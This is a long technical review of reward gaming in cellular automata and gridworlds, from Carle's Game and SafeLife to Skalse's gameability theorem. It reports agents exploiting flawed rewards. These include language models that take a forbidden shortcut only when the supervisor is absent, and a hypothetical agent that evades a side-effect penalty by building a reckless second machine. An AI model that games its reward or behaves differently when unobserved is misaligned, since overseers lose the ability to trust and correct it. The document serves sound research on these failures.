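Aaronson and colleagues consider several alternatives. One, light-cone complexity, measures how much a cell's past reveals about its future. It is low for a blank world, where there is nothing to reveal, and for fast-changing noise, whose past doesn't help predict its future. But they note that it stays high in fully mixed coffee if only one particle moves per step, because the random arrangement hardly changes and is therefore predictable from its past. The mosaic of blocks would also score high for this reason. Another alternative, sophistication, separates structure from noise more cleanly in theory, but it is uncomputable and stays low for anything that a short random program typically produces, including the coffee tendrils.

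### Open-endedness

Kasewa seems to have wanted what artificial life researchers call an open-ended system, one that keeps producing new and interesting things without settling down. Turning this definition into a test has proved difficult. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) points out that a program that prints every string in order is open-ended under a broad class of complexity measures, which is much the same trick as counting in binary with blocks.

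Arend Hintze made the point in 2019 with a working system, which Taylor (2020) describes in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*. Each agent starts at the centre of a grid and follows a fixed list of left, right and forward instructions. It earns points for every square it crosses, and more points if few others crossed the same square. Over the generations, the lists became harder to compress and separate runs of the experiment diverged. Hintze argued that the system met every published requirement for open-ended evolution, although it produced only longer and more varied walks. He concluded that the field needed better definitions of complexity and diversity.

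Taylor, whose own requirements were among those Hintze claimed to have met, replied that Hintze had misread some of them. He also argued that the system can only produce more of the same, because an instruction to turn left will never mean anything else. He thinks real open-endedness includes discoveries that open up new kinds of possibility. This is a good objection to Hintze's system, but it doesn't help a designer who needs a reward, because a computer can't yet score requirements that an expert has to judge. Cisneros (2023), in *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*, observes that researchers agree fairly well on what is not open-ended, but have had to revise each proposed requirement as new evidence came in. Raemon describes a similar process, in which people reject rewards for Life as they find a way to cheat each one.

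### Letting a neural network judge

A newer approach replaces the definition with a model trained on human images and text. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) used CLIP, a neural network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, with similar lists for pictures with similar content. They ran a cellular automaton, converted its frames with CLIP and compared each frame with the most similar earlier one. They rated the automaton as more open-ended when the average similarity was lower. By this measure, six clocks in a new combination should count as hardly new, because the picture looks much the same.

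Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 rules of the same family as Life, and Conway's rule came in the top 5%, which is encouraging because people had singled it out long before. They report no case of something worthless scoring well. But their search was an easier test than an agent would pose, because it chose among a fixed set of rules. An agent on a 128 × 128 board chooses among vastly more patterns and can adjust them to suit the network. Kumar and colleagues left neural cellular automata, whose rules are neural networks, out of this search because they suspected that such a flexible system might not produce meaningful structure.

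The best evidence that such scores can be gamed comes from evolved pictures. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, recreated Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing among random variations, and replaced the people with vision-language models. They measured novelty of meaning by having a model caption every image and calculating how widely the captions were spread. The highest score, 0.734, went to runs in which the models played a thousand different personalities, compared with 0.730 for the human archive. Between 10 and 20% of the images in those runs were dense, uninterpretable patterns that were almost absent from other runs. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks, which are inputs that cause a network to detect things that are not there. Purely random choices did not have this effect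 and scored 0.692.

The models picked images to suit their assigned personalities, and the misleading patterns spread as a by-product. Nobody had trained the models to raise that score. An agent rewarded for raising it would have a direct incentive to find those patterns.

### Carle's Game

Davis built Carle's Game partly to avoid hand-written rewards, which he expected agents to exploit, and the public was to judge the entries by vote. But he also supplied four optional rewards. Two reward novelty. The first is based on the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses each board and tries to reconstruct it. The second, random network distillation, trains a network to imitate another network with fixed random weights, because the imitation should be worse on unfamiliar boards. Of the other two, one rewards live cells in a particular corner, and the other rewards movement of the live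 cells' average position, which was meant to encourage gliders.

The two novelty bonuses respond differently when a familiar pattern appears in a new place. Davis tested both on a puffer, a moving pattern that leaves debris behind it, on a board whose opposite edges are joined. When the puffer left one side and reappeared on the other, the bonus from random network distillation jumped, although the pattern had not changed. The autoencoder's bonus did not jump, because that network processes a pattern the same way wherever it appears. An agent could in principle earn the random network distillation bonus by moving familiar objects to new places.

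All the exploits Davis observed were against the reward for movement, which he combined with random network distillation. The software calculated the average position as if every cell inside the area the agent could edit were at the centre, so a pattern leaving the area seemed to leap outwards. Agents that could act at every step exploited this calculation in three ways. They sent a line of live cells outwards from the edge of the area, kept cells flickering just outside it, or switched every cell in the area at once. The software treated this last action as a command to clear the board, which made the average position jump back to the centre. Clearing the board and then sending out a wave earned up to about ten times as much reward as a glider.

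Davis also tried an agent that could set the starting pattern but do nothing afterwards. Under a rule related to Conway's, it produced gliders and puffers, as he had intended. It could not use the exploits that earned the most reward, which required clearing the board or keeping the edge flickering. The novelty bonus also seems to have helped. In early trials with only the movement reward and small populations of candidate patterns, the search often got stuck before it found anything that moved.

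## What have trained agents done with hand-written rewards in simple worlds?

People found most of the exploits described so far by reasoning about what would score well. Researchers have also run experiments with trained or evolved systems in small worlds since the 1990s, and these show which exploits a search process finds. The earliest experiments used cellular automata and a score that never credited a wrong answer.

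### Evolved automata that passed the test

*Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das, 1996) describes a search for a cellular automaton that could determine whether most of its cells started as 1. The automaton is a ring of 149 cells, each 0 or 1, and each cell updates based on its own state and the states of three neighbours on either side. If most cells start as 1, every cell should end as 1, and otherwise every cell should end as 0. Each update uses only nearby cells, so information about the count has to travel around the ring. The search varied the update rule, a table of 128 output bits.

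Each run began with 100 random rules. In every generation, the program tested each rule on 100 random starting patterns, kept the 20 rules with the most correct answers, and recombined and mutated those to fill the other 80 places. If every cell starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability, nearly all patterns have close to equal numbers of each, which makes them the hardest to classify. The search rarely made progress on such patterns, so Mitchell and colleagues spread the starting patterns evenly over all proportions of 1s, which made most of them easy.

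Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das report in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* that the search settled on rules that expand blocks in 280 of 300 runs. A typical one turns the whole ring to 0 unless it finds about seven adjacent 1s, which it then spreads over the whole ring. Another 11 runs produced rules that give the same answer almost every time. Only nine found rules that compare distant regions. Where a stretch of 0s meets a stretch of 1s, the best of these rules creates a checkerboard that grows at equal speed in both directions and cuts off the shorter stretch first.

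Mitchell and colleagues then tested the evolved rules on 10,000 patterns with every cell set at random, and on longer rings:

| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expands blocks | 0.652 | 0.515 | 0.503 |
| Compares regions | 0.769 | 0.725 | 0.714 |

The block-expanding rule had scored about 0.9 during evolution, but it did worse on longer rings because they are more likely to contain a run of seven or more 1s by chance. On a random ring, such a run begins at any given cell with probability 1/2⁸, because it takes a 0 followed by seven 1s. The chance of at least one such run is about 44% on 149 cells, 90% on 599 and 98% on 999. The longest ring therefore almost always contains a block for the rule to expand, whether 1s or 0s are in the majority, so the rule is right about half the time.

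The proxy was accuracy on mostly easy patterns at one size, while the researchers wanted accuracy at every density and size. But the search was also partly responsible for the failure, since a few runs scored the same way found the better method.

Crutchfield and colleagues report that a later group reached 0.828 on 149 cells with about 2,500 times as much computation. On 999 cells its rule scored 0.723, no better than the best rule from the original runs. Another group also evolved the starting patterns used to test the rules, favouring densities that best distinguished good rules from bad ones. The resulting rule scored 0.863 on 149 cells and 0.804 on 999. *Fitness Landscape of the Cellular Automata Majority Problem* (Verel, Collard and colleagues, 2007) listed that rule as the best result known at the time.

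Two proofs from the 1990s showed that no rule of this kind can be right on every pattern at every size. The task can be solved perfectly if other kinds of rule are allowed. *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* (Fukś, 1997) does it by running one simple rule for half the time and a second for the rest. *A sequential solution to the density classification task using an intermediate alphabet* (Perrotin, Balbi and Ruivo, 2024) does it with a single rule that updates cells one after another and may use 16 extra symbols. On each trip round the ring, the rule deletes one 0 and one 1, until only the majority value is left.

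The newest experiment on this task replaces the table with a small neural network that all cells share. In *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata*, Singh (2026) trained such networks on rings of 50 cells, giving credit for each cell that voted correctly. Some networks trained only on rings where all cells used the same message code. Others also trained on rings where a minority of cells used a different code, and how much it differed varied. The second group was more accurate overall, and its accuracy hardly fell as the codes grew further apart, while the first group's declined. The difference was modest, but it is consistent with the experience of the 1990s that shortcuts are less likely to succeed on harder and more varied tests. Singh left out patterns within four percentage points of a tie, so the results do not cover the cases that exposed the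 block-expanders.

### An agent inside the Game of Life

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) placed an agent on a Game of Life board to study side effects, which are changes the agent makes that its reward function neither rewards nor penalises. The agent moves around a 26 × 26 board whose opposite edges are joined, and it can add or remove live cells next to it. The cells around the agent freeze, so it can disturb a moving pattern just by coming close. The board may also contain walls, crates that the agent can push, and "spawners" that create new live cells at random.

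The agent earns three points for each live cell it adds to a marked goal area and one point for each red cell it removes. It loses the same amount if either change is reversed, because the reward is the change in the board's value. Reaching the exit earns one more point. Green patterns often stand in the way but don't affect the reward. If the designer wants them left alone, the reward is gameable, because it ranks a quick route through a green oscillator above a slower route around it.

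To measure the damage, the software runs the board for 1,000 more steps after the agent finishes and records how often each cell is green. It does the same for a copy that the agent never touched. It then calculates the earth-mover distance between the two records, which is the smallest total penalty for rearranging one to match the other. Moving one cell's worth of green by d squares adds tanh(d/5) to the penalty, so a move of one square adds 0.20 and a move of five adds 0.76. Creating or deleting a cell adds 1. Some harmless changes aren't penalized, such as shifting a blinker's cycle by one generation, because the blinker still occupies each cell just as often.

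Wainwright and Eckersley used this measure only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to satisfy that particular test. They also argue that a penalty on green cells would miss the point, because in practice there are too many possible side effects to list.

The agents learned from the reward alone, using a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and became competent within two million steps. Side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as the agents stopped wandering and concentrated on their goals, but did not fall further as the agents got better at the task. On boards where the agent only had to reach the exit, it could cross either fragile green oscillators or turbulent yellow patterns that would grow back if disturbed. It tended to go through the green ones because they were easier to cross.

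### Charging for every changed cell

The first repair charged the agent an amount λ for every cell that differed from its starting state, apart from the goals and the agent's own position, and refunded λ when a cell returned to that state. The agent needs no simulation of the board to apply this rule, and the rule does not single out green cells. These are some of the results for the task of removing red cells, averaged over 100 test boards, with performance and disturbance as shares of the maximum possible:

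| Board | λ | Performance | Green disturbed | Yellow disturbed | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – | 69 |
| Static | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – | 153 |
| Static | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | – | 562 |
| With spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 131 |
| With spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 988 |
| With spawners | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1,001 |

On static boards, the penalty reduces damage to green patterns, as intended, but also lowers the agent's performance on its task. At λ = 1, damage falls by almost a third and performance falls only slightly. At λ = 2, both fall sharply.

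The same penalty was meant to keep the agent from disturbing the board, but when spawners are present it rewards the agent for undoing changes it didn't cause. Each new yellow cell lowers its reward by λ, and removing the cell restores that amount. At λ = 0.5, clearing two yellow cells is worth as much as removing one red cell. Disturbance of the yellow patterns rose from 0.09, about the value for an untouched board, to 0.91. Episodes that had taken 131 steps now took nearly the full 1,000. Wainwright and Eckersley observe that such an agent would destroy the spawners rather than let them create anything.

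In the navigation task, the agent reached the exit in 64% of attempts when there was no penalty. A penalty of only 0.1 reduced that to 6.7%, but the average damage to green patterns did not fall.

### Preserving the ability to do other things

A penalty on change treats all changes alike. Pushing a crate into the open and wedging it in a corner both change two cells, but only the second is permanent. Relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises the agent for making other states harder to reach, so the penalty is far larger for wedging the crate. Calculating this penalty directly is difficult in large worlds because it requires considering every pair of states. Even if each cell on a SafeLife board could only be alive or dead, there would be 2⁶⁷⁶ states, a number with 204 digits. On boards with spawners, almost every state the agent visits also never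 occurs again.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The designer chooses n auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task, and penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue them. In Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the reward becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

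Here R is the ordinary reward and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could expect under auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and then acted optimally for that reward. The penalty is therefore the average change in what the agent could still achieve if it takes the action instead of waiting. Because the penalty uses absolute values, gaining ability raises it as much as losing ability does.

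With one auxiliary reward and λ = 0.1, an action that earns one point is still worth taking if it changes the auxiliary value by less than 10. The hope is that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve, including the one the designer failed to write down, so almost any auxiliary value will reflect the loss.

Earlier work in tiny grids had used many random auxiliary rewards. For SafeLife, Turner and colleagues used one, and did not design it by hand. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, and that number became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to estimate Q for it, and then 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty. For comparison, other agents trained on the ordinary reward alone (the baseline) or with the starting-state penalty:

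| Task | AUP: side effects, share of baseline | AUP: reward against baseline | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add cells, easy static board | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove cells, easy static board | About 75% | About equal | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Add cells, crowded static board | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
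| Add cells, with spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The last row is the strongest result, because the starting-state penalty had failed with spawners. AUP does not penalize the agent for yellow cells that appear whether it acts or waits. On the removal task, however, AUP eliminated only a quarter of the side effects, and on all three static boards the cruder starting-state penalty protected the green patterns as well or better.

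Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on the easy board in the first row, and tested agents on the same boards used for training. Side effects tended to rise when they trained on more boards, but AUP still caused fewer than the baseline in every configuration they tried. With the penalty weight λ at 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at larger values it stopped moving entirely. The results with four and eight auxiliary rewards surprised the researchers, because adding more had reduced side effects in the tiny grids without hurting performance.

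The most interesting finding is that a single arbitrary reward works at all. Turner and colleagues suspect that the values of different goals rise and fall together, so losing the ability to pursue one usually means losing the ability to pursue others. If so, AUP protects what the designer wants only to the extent that its value rises and falls with the values of other goals. A designer who cared about one particular blinker, on which little else depended, would get less protection.

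Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, kept the task reward unchanged and trained a second, "safe" agent only to avoid side effects. They penalised the main agent when its action probabilities differed from the safe agent's. A safe agent trained on one SafeLife task could guide agents on other tasks without more training, with results comparable to those of the starting-state penalty. But the safe agent learned from SafeLife's own measure of side effects at each step, so this method makes a measure easier to reuse but does not correct errors in it. Miret and colleagues also found that when a policy had few side effects, it was often because the agent did very little.

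### Ways around a side-effect penalty

Every such penalty compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and an agent may be able to exploit the comparison. Suppose a glider is about to destroy a block, and the agent earns a one-off reward for deflecting it. If the penalty compares the board with one on which the agent never acted, the surviving block counts as a side effect, because the glider would have destroyed it. After collecting its reward, the agent would do best to destroy the block itself. Wainwright and Eckersley mention this behavior, called offsetting, as a risk of comparing against an untouched board.

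AUP avoids it by restarting the comparison at every step. Once the agent has saved the block, doing nothing leaves it safe, so destroying it would incur a penalty. However, this method creates a bias towards inaction at the wrong moment. Wainwright and Eckersley give the example of an agent driving a car. If the agent compares its options with what would happen if it stopped acting, it may conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive choice. Under AUP's formula, steering to avoid a crash would count as a change from the default.

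The formula also measures only what the agent itself could achieve. If the agent can build a second machine, it could build one that pursues the task recklessly but leaves the agent's own abilities roughly unchanged. The penalty for building it would be small. On later steps, the machine would do its damage whether the agent acted or waited, so the difference between the two would be close to zero.

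One reply is that SafeLife's agents never come close to this, since they place cells one at a time and the original agents struggled even to find the exit. But that describes only these agents, and Life has guns and other patterns that keep acting long after their builder has left. A stronger reply is to compare the whole board with an untouched copy, as SafeLife's test does, which counts damage whatever its cause. But that standard reintroduces the problem of offsetting and requires simulating the world without the agent.

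### Language models in the safety gridworlds

In 2017 Leike and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms on the five *AI Safety Gridworlds* where the observed reward differs from the hidden score. Neither algorithm solved them satisfactorily. The language models that Çağatan and Zhao tested in 2026 also had trouble with them.

The researchers' firmest evidence comes from models they trained themselves, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, these models scored near the bottom on both the observed reward and the hidden score. The gap between the two appeared only after training on the observed reward. In the world modelled on the boat race, models of every size learned to step back and forth over one arrow tile. The two largest collected an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score of about zero, where driving laps would have earned nearly 50.

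Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. They say the models are competent enough to find a nearby source of reward at once, and so never try a full lap. Their figures suggest that exploration is only part of the problem. A larger model that drove laps without training on the task had a hidden score of 48.4 but an observed reward of 24.1. If 50 steps of good driving earn only two points more than 50 steps of shuffling, the reward would barely favor laps even for a model that discovered them.

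In another world, the observed reward penalises a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always penalises it. The observed reward clearly favours taking the shortcut when the supervisor is absent, and the trained models took it. At 14 billion parameters, the observed reward reached about 40 and the hidden score about 25, in runs that had not fully converged. Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps, showing the model more of its own history, and rewarding randomness in its choices, but none of these changed the outcome. A prompt that encouraged the model to consider unexplored regions only delayed it.

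The tests without training are harder to interpret, because the researchers gave the models no goal. When they did tell one model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, so some of the apparent gaming occurred because the model hadn't been told the task. Good scores can also mislead. In a world that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, one model scored highly because it misidentified the off switch as an object to pick up and walked into it.

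Agents can behave badly even when the reward is sound. In a world where the observed reward and the hidden score are identical, smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode. Each step costs a point, so drowning early scored better than wandering for a long time without finding the goal. Reaching the goal would have scored far better than either. The reward ranked the three outcomes sensibly, but the models had rarely reached the goal.

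### Penalties for known exploits

A designer who knows how an agent cheats can try to penalise the cheating. Osei did this with the cleaning robot that could hide dirt under a rug. A neural network trained only on the sensor's count of clean-looking cells scored 23 out of a possible 24 and delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei then added a penalty of one for each rug placed over dirt, and one for any dirt the robot was still carrying at the end. The retrained robot also scored 23, but it placed no rugs and delivered two of the four loads.

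Osei proves a neat identity for this world. Each patch of dirt that disappears from the sensor has either reached the bin, gone under a rug or stayed in the robot's grip, so over an episode

gain in proxy reward = true reward + cost.

A mechanism that stopped the robot after K violations would therefore keep the true reward from falling more than K below the gain in proxy reward. Osei did not test such a mechanism.

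The identity also shows that the repair assumes a lot, because subtracting the cost from the proxy gives the true reward. The robot never received the true reward as a signal, but a designer who could calculate the cost could have calculated the true reward too. That is easy in a world with exactly two ways to cheat, both known in advance. The experiment also used only one layout. The repaired robot had 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning to learn from, so its behavior cannot be credited to the penalty alone. Osei writes that the repaired robot abandoned no dirt, but the reported cost of one, with no rugs placed, implies that it was still holding a load when it finished.

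If the exploits are unknown, the designer might let the agent train, watch what it does and correct the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how this can fail in a gridworld where the proxy reward wrongly rewards a robot for standing at a sprinkler. The trained robot goes to the sprinkler and stays there. One repair method then collects feedback on the robot's behaviour, but this corrects the reward only for the area near the sprinkler. The next robot goes back to the same place, and performance does not improve. The paper proposes a different method, which needed relatively few comparisons between behaviours to produce a nearly optimal robot.

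### How often a wrong reward does harm

Most of these worlds had a loophole by design, so they cannot show how common gaming is when a designer writes a reasonable but imperfect reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) came closer to measuring this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, managing blood sugar and playing an Atari game.

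*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists three types of error in proxy rewards: misweighting, ontological and scope errors. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities in the wrong proportions, as SafeLife's reward does by giving green patterns a weight of zero. A proxy with an ontological error rewards a different quantity from the intended one, such as clean-looking cells instead of delivered dirt. A proxy with a scope error measures the right quantity over too narrow a range, such as testing a voting rule on only one size of ring.

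Pan and colleagues then trained agents of varying ability, for example by changing the size of the neural network. In five of the nine cases, agents that earned more of the proxy reward earned less of the true one. In four of those five, the decline was abrupt, and the agents' behaviour changed in kind once they passed some level of ability. In one traffic task, the designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded the cars' average speed. Smaller networks merged cars onto the motorway more or less as intended, while larger ones learned to hold cars on the slip road so that traffic already on the motorway could keep moving fast. The proxy was also wrong in the other four cases, but optimising it more strongly did not reduce the true reward over the range of agents they tested.

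## Can a simplified reward be safe whatever policy the agent follows?

Pan and colleagues found four harmless proxies, but they tested them only with the agents they had trained. A designer would rather have a guarantee that covers every policy an agent might adopt. Then no policy change that raised the proxy reward could lower the true reward, regardless of the network's size or when training stopped. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may randomize its actions, a useful proxy can have this guarantee only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

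### The definition of gameability

The definition compares two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, over a set of policies Π in a fixed environment. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of policy π under each. The two rewards are gameable relative to Π if it contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The rewards R₁ and R₂ are ungameable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. They can still be ungameable if one gives two policies different returns and the other gives them the same return. But a single reversal makes them gameable, however small the difference in return and however odd the policies.

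Some ungameable pairs of rewards are uninteresting. A reward is trivial on Π if every policy in Π has the same return under it, which makes it useless for training. Two rewards are equivalent on Π if they put its policies in the same order, ties included, so the proxy simplifies nothing. A designer hopes for a proxy between these extremes, one that ties some policies the true reward ranks differently but never reverses the order of any two.

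Such pairs are easy to find among ordinary functions. Skalse's later forum post about the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, gives the example of ReLU and tanh, two common neural network functions. ReLU turns every negative number into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, while tanh increases everywhere. ReLU therefore gives −3 and −1 the same value, but whenever it ranks one number above another, so does tanh. If reward functions could be related in this way, designers could look for safe simplifications that leave out much of what people care about.

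### A robot with three rooms

A small example from the paper seems to bear this hope out. A robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives it eight policies, and its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. The owner cares about all three equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. One proxy leaves out the kitchen, and another leaves out the bedroom as well:

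| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 0, 0] is gameable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. The proxy [1, 1, 0] never reverses the owner's preference in this way. When it ranks one set of rooms above another, their proxy scores differ by at least one point. The omitted kitchen is worth only one point, so counting it can at most make the true scores equal.

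Rounding can also be safe. If the true reward for the attic, bedroom and kitchen is [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is ungameable, because any two rooms together are worth at least 2.5 and no single room is worth more than 2. If the kitchen were worth 3, the same proxy would fail, because it ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that omissions are safe when everything omitted matters less in total than any one thing included. But to apply this rule, the designer needs to know roughly how much the omitted things are worth, and could often have included them with that knowledge.

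### What chance does to a simplification

The safe proxy stops being safe if the robot may toss a coin. Suppose it cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails. Its expected return is 0.5 under both the proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else gets 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the coin-tossing policy above the kitchen policy, while the true reward ranks it below.

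Skalse and colleagues make the point with an agent that moves along a line, where the true reward follows a bell curve and the proxy is a step. Three places are enough to show it in numbers. Suppose that at each step the agent chooses where to be:

| | Best place | Middle place | Worst place |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The proxy gives the two better places the same reward and the worst place less. It never reverses the true ranking of two policies that each stay in one place, but it can when a policy randomizes between places. Staying in the middle earns 4 per step in true reward and 1 from the proxy, while a coin flip between the two ends earns 5.5 in true reward and only 0.5 from the proxy.

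Changing the proxy's value for the middle place doesn't help much. A gamble that reaches the best place with probability p, and the worst otherwise, has a true value of 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p, which exceeds the middle place's 4 when p is above 1/3. Its proxy value is p, which exceeds the middle place's proxy value, m, when p is above m. The two rewards therefore rank every such gamble the same way against the middle place only if m is exactly 1/3. If m is 0.4, for example, a gamble with p = 0.35 is better than the middle place under the true reward (4.15 against 4) but worse under the proxy (0.35 against 0.4). If m is 1/3, the proxy is the true reward with 1 subtracted and the result divided by 9, so the only safe proxy that separates the best place from the worst is the original reward in different units.

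### Visit counts

The same thing happens in larger worlds because a policy's return depends only on its visit counts. The visit count F_π(s, a) is the number of times the agent should expect to take action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ. To get the return, multiply each count by the reward for that state and action, and add up the results:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F_π(s, a).

This is a dot product of two lists of numbers, one describing the policy and one describing the reward, so switching rewards changes only the second list. On the nine-cell Life board, each list has 5,120 entries. If the agent leaves a horizontal blinker alone and γ is 0.9, only two of its visit counts are above zero. It does nothing to a horizontal blinker at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, for a count of 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … ≈ 5.26, and nothing to a vertical blinker at the steps between, for a count of about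 4.74. The two counts add up to 10, so a reward of 3 points a step for live cells gives a return of 30, and a reward of 4 points a step for changed cells gives 40, as before.

One can picture each policy as a point in space, with its visit counts as coordinates, and each reward as a direction. Expected return increases at a constant rate in that direction, and policies with equal returns lie on flat sheets at right angles to it. Because expected return is linear in this space, a proxy that gives two policies the same return is also constant along every line parallel to the one joining them. Nonlinear functions don't have this constraint, which is why ReLU can be constant over negative inputs while tanh increases there.

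### Mixing the best policy with the worst

The impossibility proof is shortest if the agent may use non-stationary policies, which can depend on everything that has happened so far and not only on the present state. If two rewards are ungameable and neither is trivial, some policy is best under both, namely one with the highest J₂ among the policies with the highest J₁. Any policy with a higher J₂ would have a lower J₁, so the rewards would rank the two policies in opposite orders, which ungameability rules out. Similar reasoning gives a policy that is worst under both.

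Now let π_λ be the policy that tosses a weighted coin once, at the start, and then follows the best policy throughout with probability λ or the worst with probability 1 − λ. Its return is

J(π_λ) = λ J(best) + (1 − λ) J(worst)

under either reward. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns climb steadily from their minimum to their maximum. For any policy π there is therefore exactly one value α at which π_α has the same J₁ as π, and exactly one value β at which π_β has the same J₂.

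If α is smaller than β and δ is halfway between them, then π_δ has a higher J₁ than π and a lower J₂, so the rewards are gameable. If α is larger than β, the same midpoint gives a lower J₁ and a higher J₂, so the rewards are again gameable. Therefore α and β must be equal, and every policy lies the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rewards. The rewards put all policies in the same order, so they are equivalent.

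The mixture π_λ needs memory because the agent has to stick to the result of its toss. A stationary policy acts on the current state alone, and averaging the action probabilities of two stationary policies produces quite different behaviour from the mixture. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, an agent in a corridor that tosses a coin once and then always goes left or always goes right will be 100 squares from its starting point after 100 steps, while an agent that tosses at every step will be about eight squares away on average.

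For this reason, they write that the mixing argument cannot be applied to stationary policies. In the corridor, however, a stationary policy can reproduce the single toss. The agent tosses a coin in its starting square, then goes right in every square to the right of it and left in every square to the left. This gives the same visit counts as the mixture. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows more generally that the visit counts of all stationary policies form the convex hull of those of the deterministic ones, so the region contains every mixture of its points. Some stationary policy therefore has the same visit counts as π_λ, and the same return under every reward. With this extra step, the mixing proof extends to the full set of stationary policies.

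This argument fails on smaller sets, which may lack the best policy, the worst policy or the mixtures between them. Skalse and colleagues' own proof covers many of those sets. It requires only that the policy set contain an *open set*, meaning a collection in which any policy's action probabilities can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the collection. Every policy in an open set must give every action some chance in every state, because a probability of zero could not be lowered. The agent therefore has some chance of visiting every state, and its visit counts completely determine its policy. As a result, an open set of policies corresponds to an open set of visit counts.

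Inside that region, let u₁ be the direction in which J₁ rises fastest and u₂ the direction in which J₂ does, both drawn as arrows of length one with an angle θ between them. Take a small step in the direction u₁ − u₂. The change in J₁ is proportional to

u₁ · (u₁ − u₂) = 1 − cos θ,

and the change in J₂ is proportional to

u₂ · (u₁ − u₂) = cos θ − 1.

Unless the arrows point the same way, the step raises J₁ and lowers J₂, so the two rewards rank the policies at its ends in opposite order and are gameable. If the arrows point the same way, the rewards rank all policies in the same order, not only those in the small region, because each reward's arrow has the same direction at every point. In the example with three places, u₁ − u₂ takes some of the agent's time away from the middle place and gives about two thirds of it to the best place and one third to the worst, which is a weighted version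 of the coin-flip.

### The theorem and the way people cite it

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions where the agent can reach every state, with no other assumption about how the environment moves between states. If a policy set contains an open set, any two reward functions that are ungameable and non-trivial on the policy set must be equivalent on it. The set of all stationary policies meets this condition because the policies that give every action a positive probability form an open set within it.

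Suppose that some true reward captures flourishing on a finite Life board, and that the agent may follow any stationary policy. A count of live cells is then gameable against the true reward unless the two rank all policies identically, including ties. The same applies to density, change, novelty and Kokotajlo's list. Choosing a different formula doesn't avoid the problem if that formula also leaves something out.

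In their abstract, Skalse and colleagues overstate their result, writing that two rewards "can only be unhackable if one of them is constant". This leaves out equivalent rewards and is false if taken literally, since no change of policy can raise a reward while lowering twice that reward. The abstract of an earlier version, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, has the same omission but uses the word "ungameable". Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) repeat it in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, citing the theorem as proof that exploits exist for any non-trivial proxy. *Correlated Proxies* instead leaves out constant proxies and mentions only those that match the true reward up to scaling. Skalse's forum post gives both cases.

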